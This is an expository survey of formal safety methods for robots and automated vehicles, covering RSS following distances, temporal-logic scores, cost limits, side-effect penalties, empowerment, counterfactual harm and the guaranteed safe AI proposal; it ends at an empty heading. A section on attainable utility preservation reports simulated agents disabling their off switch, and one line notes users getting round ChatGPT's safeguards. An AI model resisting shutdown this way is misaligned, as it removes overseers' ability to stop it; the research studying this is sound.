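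Engineers can apply such a rule to a driving program they cannot inspect. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the program drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a switch gives control to a simpler controller that carries out the proper response. The switch returns control to the program once the condition holds with some margin. Unlike a safety filter, which adjusts the program's commands, this switch temporarily replaces the program.

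The rules need not be very cautious. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) derives an RSS condition for two vehicles at an intersection and tests it in simulation. No collisions occurred from starting positions that met the condition, while about 90 per cent of those that failed it led to a collision in at least one simulation.

### Errors that appeared when others formalised the rule

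Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote an early version of RSS precisely enough for a theorem prover and found several inconsistencies:

- The response time covers a car's reaction to danger, but not the time it takes to observe the other car. The formula assumes that each car knows the other's speed instantly.
- One limit on acceleration applied at the last moment before the situation became dangerous, so a car would have had to foresee the danger in order to obey it.
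- A rear car that had come to a full stop in a dangerous situation could never move forward again.

The third problem seems to have been a matter of wording. Under the October 2018 version, a stopped car must not start driving while the situation is dangerous. The first problem is more serious. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars using the formula with delayed measurements will crash. An obvious repair is to include the observation delay in the response time, ρ. In the example, a delay of 0.2 seconds would raise ρ to 0.7 seconds and the gap from 40 metres to about 47. Roohi and colleagues say that any repair would need its own formal proof.

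Part of that proof now exists. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to check a following distance that accounts for response time. Their invariant is that a rear car braking at b_min would never stop beyond the stopping point of a front car braking at b_max. They also proved that the distance is minimal, because some permitted behaviour leads to a collision if the cars start even slightly closer together. Both results cover cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other in one lane, but the paper leaves sideways motion for later work.

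Another limit of the proofs by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and by Strauss and Mitsch is that they assume the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. The proofs are correct under that assumption, but they don't cover cases such as a new car behind an old lorry. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, but now the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car gains 0.75 metres during the response time and another 1.1 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of nearly 2 metres. Koopman and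 colleagues add a second formula for such cases.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects instead that RSS describes the motion of cars with equations but does not state its rules in a logic, so nobody can derive what follows from them. The paper offers a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively.

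### Ice, hills and worn brakes

Koopman and colleagues are mainly concerned that nobody knows the right numbers to put into the formula. Braking rates depend on the tyres, the slope, the bend in the road, the temperature of the brakes and even the strength of a driver's leg. They also depend on the road surface under each tyre during the stop, which can differ from the average over the kilometre. For example, the front car may brake on cleared tarmac while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

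They calculated how much this changes the distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The front car can brake at up to 1 g, or 9.8 metres per second squared.

| Rear car's weakest braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g (good grip) | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695 m |

A manufacturer who wants one gap that is safe everywhere would have to choose the 695 metres in the last row, which other drivers would not tolerate on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues also list events that even this gap would not cover because they break the assumptions, such as a boulder falling in front of the lead car, a car sliding backwards down an icy hill, and a spill of slime eels on the road.

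They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as flat dry tarmac or a steep road with ice. Engineers prove a safe following distance for each, and the car switches between them as conditions change. It might switch to the icy one before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow down sharply when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. The proof then holds if the car has chosen the right domain, which is a matter of probability. This makes the uncertainty easier to locate but does not reduce it. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed one of the three authors, so these objections come from people who were trying to improve RSS.

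### Agreed assumptions

Defenders of RSS reply that society can choose the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the braking and response parameters, because these define what a driver may reasonably assume about others. The values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, is a step towards this. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but does not fix their values.

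Some such agreement is necessary because the strictest assumption, that the front car could stop instantly, would make traffic impractical. With b_max infinite, each car would need enough room to stop as if the car in front were already stationary. In the 20-metre-per-second example, the gap would grow from 40 to 65 metres.

But the car in front may brake harder than the agreed number. Suppose regulators settle on 8 metres per second squared and the front car, with sports tyres, brakes at 10. It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so in the worst case the rear car is 5 metres short and hits it. Under RSS the rear car is not to blame, though this does not make the passengers' injuries any less severe. The rule lets a court or an insurer check from recorded speeds and distances whether each car did its duty, and it gives manufacturers a definite target. Like the "tolerable risk" of ISO/IEC, the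 agreed number depends on what a society will accept, and the theorem holds for whichever number that society picks.

### Rules that produce a score

The rules so far concern distance and speed at each moment. Other rules mention time. A household might want the robot to slow down within half a second whenever a child comes within a metre, or to turn off the burner within ten minutes. Signal temporal logic, which the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, can express such rules. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities. It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with two operators for time:

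- G[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- F[a,b] φ: φ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now.

The burner rule is F[0,600] (burner off). The rule about the child is

G[0,∞] (d < 1 → F[0,0.5] v < 0.3)

where d is the distance to the child in metres and v the robot's speed in metres per second.

A recording of the robot's motion either satisfies such a formula or violates it. The robustness score also measures by how much. It is positive if the motion satisfies the formula and negative if the motion violates it. For an inequality such as d − 0.5 ≥ 0, the score is the value of the left-hand side. "Not" reverses the sign of a score. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest score over its time interval, and F takes the largest.

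Suppose the robot has ten seconds to bring the pot to within 10 centimetres of a mark on the counter and must stay half a metre from the child throughout. With c as the distance to the mark, the rule is

G[0,10] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0) and F[0,10] (0.1 − c ≥ 0)

On one route the robot comes within 0.6 metres of the child and stops 5 centimetres from the mark. The two parts score 0.1 and 0.05, so the route scores 0.05. On another route it stays at least 0.8 metres from the child but gets no closer than 20 centimetres to the mark. The parts score 0.3 and −0.1, so the route scores −0.1. A planner that can predict the robot's motion can search for the commands that give the highest score. The score also measures how large an error in the distances would have to be to change the result. If the score is 0.05, no error smaller than 5 centimetres can turn success into failure.

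The score has weaknesses as a measure of danger. It uses only the worst moment, so a robot that comes within 40 centimetres of the child for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for ten seconds. It also compares quantities that have no common unit. Suppose a third part of the rule limits the tilt of the pot, and the robot has 5 degrees of tilt and 5 centimetres of distance to spare. If distances are in metres, the distance margin is 0.05, the smallest, so the planner tries to increase the distance. In millimetres the same margin is 50, so the planner tries to reduce the tilt instead. The designer has to decide how many degrees of tilt are worth a centimetre of distance from the child.

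Two reasonable formulas can also classify the same motion differently. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) reports robustness scores for 1,000 random simulated drives of ten seconds each. Under the RSS rules, 771 drives scored above zero, compared with 406 under another specification, labelled CAS. The two specifications classified 403 drives differently. RSS was more lenient on 384 of these and stricter on 19, so neither specification is simply a tighter version of the other.

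### Cost limits

A robot that learns by trial and error usually works with averages instead of single recordings. Researchers describe its problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for harmful events and a limit D on it. The robot looks for the policy (its way of choosing actions) that solves

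maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ D

where E means the average over many runs, r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor, at or slightly below 1, that reduces the weight of later events.

One common method turns the limit into a penalty. The designer chooses the limit, D, and a program finds the penalty, λ. The robot maximises reward minus λ times cost, while the program raises λ whenever the average cost exceeds D and lowers it when the average is below D. In the household example, the robot went past the child when the penalty was 5 and around the child when it was 7.

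The limit applies only on average, whereas a barrier function or an RSS rule has to hold on every trip. A robot can therefore meet the limit by mixing safe and dangerous trips. Suppose the direct route takes 8 seconds and splashes someone on 2 per cent of trips, while the detour takes 14 seconds and never does. A splash has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.01 per trip, and there is no discounting. The best policy is to choose between the routes at random with equal probability, which averages 11 seconds and splashes someone on 1 per cent of trips. This satisfies the limit, but a parent who sees the robot take the direct route past the child would probably not call that trip safe.

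Discounting can also make delayed harm count for very little. If the robot takes one step per second and γ = 0.99, a scald ten minutes after the robot's decision counts about 1/400 as much as an immediate one. The pot handle sticking out over the counter's edge would therefore add very little to the expected cost, even if the designer had remembered to assign scalds a high cost.

### Rare disasters and tail risk

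Frequent small harms and rare large ones can also have the same average cost. Suppose robot A splashes someone's sleeve, a harm with a cost of 1, on one trip in 100. Robot B severely burns someone, a harm with a cost of 1,000, on one trip in 100,000. Both have an average cost of 0.01 per trip, so both satisfy a constrained decision process with a limit of 0.01.

Researchers who want to give disasters more weight often use conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction q of cases. It does not help here if q is 1 per cent. For robot A, the worst 1 per cent of trips are exactly the ones with a splash, and their average cost is 1. For robot B, the worst 1 per cent is 1,000 trips out of every 100,000. One of them costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the average is again 1. The two robots only come apart when q is smaller:

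| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any harm | 1% | 0.001% |
| Average cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 0.001% | 1 | 1,000 |

B is a thousand times safer than A when measured by the probability of harm. The two are equally safe by average cost, and A is a thousand times safer than B by the strictest tail measure. All five rows are calculated correctly from the same facts. Which row to use depends on how much worse a severe burn is than many small splashes, and the designer already took a position on that by setting the costs at 1 and 1,000.

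The strict measures are also the hardest to estimate. A robot that makes ten trips a day takes 27 years to make 100,000 trips. Even then, there is a 37 per cent chance that robot B has not burned anyone, in which case its record would look better than A's.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to argue against statistical definitions of safety for cars. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours, and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this by driving would take at least a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. Roohi and colleagues calculate that this would take 1,000 employees driving day and night for 114 years. The test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think simulation solves the problem, because validating the simulator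 is as hard as validating the car.

A rule such as RSS removes the need for a billion hours of driving to test the car's decisions, since the proof covers every case within its assumptions. The sensors would still need that much testing, because a car that fails to detect a lorry cannot keep its distance from it. To reduce it, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect each object, and estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough. If each of two systems fails about once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If fog disables the camera and the laser scanner together, the failures are not independent, and the true rate of joint failure could be thousands of times higher.

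## General definitions of harm and side effects

A cost limit covers only the harms that a designer has listed and assigned a cost, and a barrier function h covers only the quantity it encodes. Some researchers have therefore tried to define harm in general terms that apply in any kitchen, street or hospital without a list of hazards.

### Asimov's First Law

The best-known attempt comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. He introduced the First Law of Robotics in a story of May 1941 and stated it with two others in March 1942, according to *Laws of Robotics* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires the robot to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

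Asimov left "harm" undefined, so a claim to satisfy his First Law can mean very little. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a roboticist who worked with rescue robots recalls a researcher telling the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources, and would have avoided a hot oven in the same way.

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni tried to define part of that law precisely. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

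They worked with planning programs, which describe the world in logical statements and search for a sequence of actions that makes a goal G true. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start, W_j the description after action j, and n the number of actions. Let C be a condition that objects can meet, such as "x is intact". Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of constraint:

- dont-disturb(C): if an object meets C in W₀, it still meets C in every W_j.
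- restore(C): if an object meets C in W₀, it meets C in W_n, unless G requires otherwise.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore constraint. Suppose the household protects intact objects with dont-disturb and closed cupboards with restore. A robot sent for a plate may open the cupboard but has to close it afterwards. If it can reach the plate only by smashing a vase, it refuses the order.

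The planner checks the effects of each new action against the dont-disturb constraints. If an action could violate a constraint, the planner can drop it or add a step that prevents the violation. For example, the software agent can copy a file to tape before deleting it. The constraints never contradict each other, because they only forbid the robot to create new violations, and a robot that changes nothing creates none.

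This covers less than Asimov's law because someone still has to write a condition C for everything worth protecting. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the robot knows the whole initial state, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world. The last assumption fails, for example, when a child is in the kitchen where the robot works. They leave open how much harm a robot may do to achieve its goal.

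They are doubtful about the second half of the First Law, which requires the robot to prevent harm. A robot that doesn't know what people are trying to do might clear away the ingredients while someone is still cooking. They expect that users would find such a robot extremely annoying, and that it might neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers.

### Penalties for side effects

Later researchers replaced the conditions with a general measure of change. The robot earns its usual reward r, minus a penalty for how far the state s has moved from a baseline state s′:

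r − β d(s; s′)

Here d measures the difference and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a constraint because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out tasks that require them, such as making an omelette. With a suitable β, a robot breaks eggs for a large reward but does not break a vase to save a few seconds.

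They build d from reachability, which measures how easily the robot can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes. If γ = 1, this is the best achievable probability of ever arriving. An obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the robot loses nothing more by breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of reachability over all states z:

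d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_z max { R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 }

where |S| is the number of states. They call this relative reachability.

Suppose a kitchen holds two vases and its state records only which of them are intact. The robot can reach all four states at the start. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two states, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 0.75. With 100 vases, breaking one still gives a penalty of 0.5 and breaking all of them gives almost exactly 1, but the penalty for breaking ten is nearly the same as for breaking a hundred.

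The definition also treats scalding a child as no worse than breaking a vase. If the state records whether she has been scalded, scalding her makes half the reachable states unreachable, just as breaking one vase does. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. The definition would then again depend on people's judgements about particular harms.

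Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use auxiliary goals instead of states. These are reward functions that the robot does not pursue but should remain able to pursue. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the robot could still collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. With n auxiliary goals, attainable utility preservation replaces the reward R with

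R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

(The 2019 version divides the penalty by the total of the Q_i(s, ∅) instead of by n, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.)

Suppose a robot earns 2 for taking the direct route, which breaks a vase, and 1.5 for taking a detour. Breaking the vase lowers the only auxiliary goal by 1, and the detour doesn't change it. The direct route then scores 2 − λ, so the robot takes the detour if λ is more than 0.5. If the designer adds nine goals unrelated to the vase, the average change falls to 0.1, and the robot takes the detour only if λ is more than 5.

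The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues picked them at random, reasoning that a change that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. In one of their test worlds, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline, the state that the robot compares the world with. Using the starting state, an obvious choice, gives the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating is irreversible, so a robot with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. The household robot would likewise have a reason to stop the child from eating her lunch.

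A better baseline here is the world in which the robot never acted, since the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But this inaction baseline can make the robot undo a good result. In another test, a vase moves towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot receives a penalty for it at every step. The robot therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

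Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both avoid rewarding a robot for undoing its own actions by using a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A robot that lifts a vase is penalized once, at the time, and gains nothing by putting it back.

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed harm, because by the time a vase breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. To catch delayed harm, the robot can project two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, and compare them. This could cover the pot handle that sticks out over the counter. If the robot's world model predicts that the child will get up and pull the handle, the two futures differ, and the robot receives a penalty even though nobody wrote a rule about handles. However, this requires a world model that can predict what children do.

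Krakovna and colleagues trained simulated agents in small grid worlds and scaled the results so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. The results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99 were:

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Keep the vase off the belt | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
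| Don't push a box into a corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In two of the three tests the agent did well without any penalty, and a penalty with the wrong baseline reduced its score to zero. The good scores also depended on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see and which the designer would not have for a new kitchen. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on this measure.

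The stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot is driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the robot gets no extra penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A kitchen robot has the same problem if "doing nothing" means that its arms go limp while it holds a pot of boiling water. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that one is hard to define without reference to the task.

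### Why a penalty might apply to improvements

Relative reachability, as first proposed, penalises only losses in what a robot can achieve. Turner and colleagues also penalise gains, even though it seems harmless for a robot to become better able to do what people want. They do this to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. A robot that has been shut down cannot achieve any goal, so if its owner is about to switch it off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

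The tests used five grid worlds, each with one behaviour the agent had to avoid: cornering a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The full method, with 30 random auxiliary goals, passed all five tests. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the vase and off-switch tests, and a version of the new method that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test.

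A version that learned by trial and error, without predicting future outcomes, also disabled the switch. The shutdown came two steps later, so a robot that did nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. In a simplified case with a discount factor of γ = 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step gives a penalty of 1, while comparing it with being shut down gives 1/(1 − γ) = 250.

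The drawback is that the penalty also applies to improvements. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can hinder desirable changes more than a penalty on losses alone. If a robot repairs a broken lift, for example, it can reach more of the building, and that gain is penalized as a side effect.

### From grid worlds to SafeLife

These grid worlds had a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. They called side effects a large, unsolved problem and thought both methods needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

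*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells, many of them in fragile patterns, did not affect the reward, and the test measured how much the agent disturbed them.

The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number then served as the only auxiliary goal, although nobody had told the network that green cells mattered. Turner and colleagues compared the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty:

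| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear | 111% | 39% |

An agent trained with a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than one trained with attainable utility preservation in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared by themselves, it usually earned no reward because it wandered erratically.

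These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells, but the agents still did a lot of damage. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, and the results varied between environments. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why. Raising the penalty weight made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving altogether, which again makes a robot safe but useless.

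Somebody therefore has to choose the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the system runs, using conformal methods, statistical techniques that turn past errors into guarantees about error rates. It also replaces the values Q_i with arbitrary scores and proves bounds on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

A common rule of this type adjusts λ much as a program does under a cost limit, but after every single decision. Suppose the target is one bad outcome in 100 decisions. The program raises λ by 0.99η after each bad outcome and lowers it by 0.01η after every other decision, where η is a step size. After T decisions with B bad outcomes, λ has changed by

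η(B − 0.01T)

If bad outcomes stop once λ is high enough, λ cannot grow without limit, so B/T must settle at 0.01 or less. This removes the need to guess λ, but someone has to report which outcomes were bad. Like a limit on the probability of harm, the guarantee also does not account for how severe each outcome is.

### Empowerment

Side-effect penalties protect the robot's own options, and people benefit only if their options happen to depend on the same things. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, also consider what the person can do. Empowerment measures how much control someone has over what happens next:

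E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over the person's possible actions A, S is the resulting state, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. If the result of each action is fully predictable, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can bring about. Someone who can bring about 16 states has 4 bits of empowerment. If a jammed door reduces that to 2 states, she has 1 bit, and if she is unconscious, she has none.

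A robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to keep her alive and uninjured, which was the purpose of the First Law, and if it also maintains its own, it has a reason to protect itself, as in the Third Law. Salge and Polani also apply the idea to how a robot responds to human actions. They think the robot doesn't need to understand human language or conventions, and that the same principle works for robots with very different bodies. They demonstrated the idea in proof-of-principle scenarios.

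Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to define good behaviour from the top down. One attraction of the bottom-up approach is that it covers harm through inaction without encouraging the robot to confine people for their safety. The robot has a reason to free someone trapped behind a jammed door, but also a reason not to lock a child in her bedroom to keep her away from the stove.

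The weakness of empowerment is that it counts options without considering what they are. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a robot destroyed the sushi on a conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, empowerment could stay the same. They also expect a robot that maximises its own empowerment to interfere with changes other people make.

The pot handle example shows the problem for a person's empowerment. The child can pull the pot down if the handle sticks out, but not if it is turned inwards. In its simplest form, empowerment never falls when an option is added, even the option to scald oneself, so the child's empowerment is at least as high with the handle out. A designer could make the robot predict what the child will do and protect the empowerment she will have afterwards. The injury would then count only to the extent that it limits what she can do, and pain that leaves her options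 unchanged would not count.

### Harm as a counterfactual

Empowerment and side-effect penalties infer harm from lost options. Other researchers ask directly whether the person is worse off. The most widely accepted definition in philosophy, according to Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula:

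h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max { 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }

The agent took action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. The formula compares this with the default action ā, summing over the outcomes y* that ā might have had. U is the value of the result to the person. The formula counts only the cases in which the default would have been better for her.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive.

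| | Treatment that sometimes does nothing | Treatment that sometimes kills |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed by the treatment, who would have lived without it | 0% | 10% |

The two treatments have the same average cost, probability of death and tail risk, because these measures depend only on whether the patient dies. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the treatment that never kills anyone. An agent that maximises U − λh, where λ > 0 is the weight on harm, also prefers it. With λ = 1 and survival worth 1, that treatment scores 0.8 and the other 0.7.

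They also applied the formula to a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average benefit was 19.3 milligrams a day, but with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. A dose slightly below the usual optimum could reduce harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the benefit.

A designer might try to get the same result more simply, by penalizing deaths after the dangerous treatment more heavily. Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of fix can fail. If an agent's objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, then some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. For instance, suppose the disease changes so that the two treatments swap effects. The extra penalty still applies to the treatment that used to kill,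 so the agent prefers the one that kills now. The theorem requires that outcomes matter to the person and that there are at least two alternatives to the default action.

The formula needs a causal model because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If half of untreated patients survive and 80 per cent of treated ones do, the share of all patients who would die if treated but live if untreated could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent, and the survival rates alone can't narrow that range. A household robot would likewise need a good model of what would have happened to the child if the robot had left the pot alone.

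### Failure to help

The comparison also depends on the default action. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, so the simple definition implies that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by taking "no gift" as the default, which makes the harm zero. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. The cases differ in what Alice is obliged to do, which the user of the formula has to know beforehand.

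If a robot watches a child pull a pot off the stove and get scalded, whether the robot did harm under the formula depends on the default action. If the default is to stand by, the robot did no harm. If the default is to move the pot, because the household bought the robot to look after the child, the robot harmed the child by failing to move it. Attainable utility preservation with a stepwise baseline does not involve this choice of default, because it never penalizes doing nothing. It therefore omits the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction.

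### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so there is no harm if we simply compare his outcomes with and without Alice's theft. Richens and colleagues fix this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. They change only what Alice did and keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve steals nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that comparison, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

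The repair requires someone to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing two. They pair this with a second case that has the same causal model but prompts a different intuition about harm. The causal model alone is therefore not enough to determine which comparison is right.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build the repair into their definition of cause. In their account, an action a rather than an alternative a′ caused an outcome o rather than o′ if:

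1. a and o both happened.
2. Some other facts exist such that, with those facts held as they actually were, a′ would have led to o′.
3. The description of a contains nothing superfluous.

In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it has mistaken for a rebel camp. The refugees would have died anyway, because the rebels were about to kill them all. But if one holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths.

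An event causes harm if it makes the person's outcome worse than a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues use a default action, while Beckers and colleagues ask how well off the person should have been. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Alerting the driver, Bob, would give him 10 seconds to react, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the crash would have. Bob says he would have avoided the stationary car if he had been alerted.

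Suppose Bob's utility is 0 for the crash, 6 for the injury from the fence, and 10 for arriving unhurt, and the default is 10. If Bob is wrong and an alert would have ended in the crash, no available action was better for him than hitting the fence, so the car did not harm him. If he is right and an alert would have let him arrive unhurt, the car harmed him. With a default of 5, the car did not harm him in either case, because his utility of 6 is above the default.

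Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the default. In another example, a system for reading brain scans misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital might compare it only with what could happen under the system, which is more accurate than doctors overall. Both sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about the default, and the definition makes that disagreement clear without resolving it.

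*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a similar definition of cause to measure how much harm was done. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues lack a sophisticated definition of actual causation. Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless actions count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it is computationally intractable except for simple models whose variables take few values. It could not handle their drug example, in which doses and symptoms vary continuously, as a robot's positions, speeds and forces do.

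## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over it

Applying Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition of harm requires a causal model and a default level of utility. Halpern also co-wrote a proposal that would use such a definition, with sixteen others including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. In that proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, since aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to pass rigorous certification.

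### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a specification, a world model, and a verifier that shows how well the system meets the specification in that model. In their formal version:

- A policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
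- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permitted range. For the kitchen robot, ψ could be the probability that it scalds nobody in a year, and the permitted range could be 0.9999 and above. The world model returns a set of distributions because the probabilities are sometimes unknown. If an engineer doesn't know how likely a child is to run, the set can include one distribution in which the child always runs and another in which the child never does, and the robot has to pass under both.

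The specification should also encode how much risk society accepts, ideally decided through collective deliberation, much like the ISO/IEC concept of "tolerable risk". The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where possible. If the specification concerns scalds, for example, the model has to include the pot's handle.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't think tests can replace a safety guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Failures fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory.

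### Options for the world model

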